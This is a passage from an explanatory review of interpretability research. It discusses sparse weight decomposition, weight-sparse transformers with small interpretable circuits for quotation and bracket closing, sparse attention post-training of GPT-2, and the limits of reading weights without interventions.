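Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, choose between such products by requiring $A$ and $B$ to consist mostly of zeros, so each unit reads from and writes to few places. The product is then usually only approximately equal to $W$. Using less than 1% as much data, they matched other methods' accuracy when replacing a single matrix. They also applied the method to one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model. To find and test circuits, they still had to rank the units and then keep or ablate the highest-ranked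 ones.

A sparse division is easier to understand, which is a reason to prefer it, but sparsity alone doesn't show that the network uses that division. Bushnaq and colleagues have some better evidence. When they allowed their method eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders kept adding features. The number of pieces in use therefore doesn't depend only on how many they allow. It could still change with the rule for what counts as simple, and they acknowledge that they have no general measure of simplicity.

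Some purposes may not require a complete list of parts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of examples, which takes much less computing power.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid dividing a tangled network by training one that is less tangled:

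1. They train transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tighten this limit until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains.
2. For each of 20 simple tasks, they search for the smallest circuit that still performs well when they hold everything outside it at its average activity.
3. They examine several of the remaining circuits connection by connection, and check their descriptions by patching.

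The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output.

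The main test was again ablation. Gao and colleagues found that the circuits worked with everything else held at its average, and that the models did badly with only the circuits ablated. They acknowledge that the test is imperfect. The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces their main results but also presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' "true computations".

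Another experiment is more convincing because it changes only the prompt, so the result doesn't depend on how the network behaves in an artificial state. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In the proposed circuit, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the words so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. A long nested list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close it with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake.

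Ordinary models of similar ability made the mistake too, which is some evidence that they count brackets in a similar way, though they could fail on long lists for other reasons. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate their activity into that of an ordinary model. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. They describe this as preliminary. The experiment shows that the translated change can steer the ordinary model, but a direction can do that even if the model doesn't normally use it.

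There are also reasons to expect sparse models to differ from ordinary networks. With so few connections, a sparse model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many components, so training removes much of the sharing that makes ordinary networks hard to explain. Some sharing remains. In the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues merged a few apparently redundant nodes by hand and rescaled what was left, but warned that this can hide superposition. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability.

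In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use only 0.22% of its attention links between words, and it predicted text almost as well as before. Circuits in their sparse models had up to 100 times fewer connections. The researchers suggest that much of a transformer's computation is redundant. The result shows that a much sparser GPT-2 can perform almost as well, but it leaves open whether the original was already computing sparsely, because retraining can reorganise a network as well as trim it.

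Removing weights doesn't reliably simplify the computation either. According to *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a trained image classifier made its weights more modular, but the circuits for recognising each class became no smaller and shared just as many parts.

### The same kind of evidence, and more of it

Reading the weights is one way to find what makes a difference to a network's behaviour. A weight, like the suppressor's −4, specifies the effect of every value its input could have, which is what interventionists mean by dependence. The weights have the advantage of containing this information for all interventions at once, including ones nobody has run. Reading them can also distinguish networks that patching one component at a time cannot.

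The weights also describe effects that never occur. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that are never active together, because millions of features share the same residual stream. To remove this interference, they multiplied the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how active $i$ is when $j$ is active:

$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

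Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' activities and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. With this formula, many more of the strongest connections made sense. But if $i$ is the component that switches off the suppressor and $j$ is the suppressor, the two are never on together, so the formula gives their connection a value of zero, even though that connection is why the answer's score is high. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition badly. Weights can also be a rough guide when researchers compare them without running the network. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, they partly predicted how strongly later units would respond to an ablation, but not the direction of the response.

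A researcher who could follow all two billion steps, and work out how any intervention would change them, would not need to run any. Other researchers have to work with a shortened description, and they can't tell by inspecting the original weights whether it leaves out something that matters. To find out, they have to change the prompt or the network and compare the result with the description's prediction.
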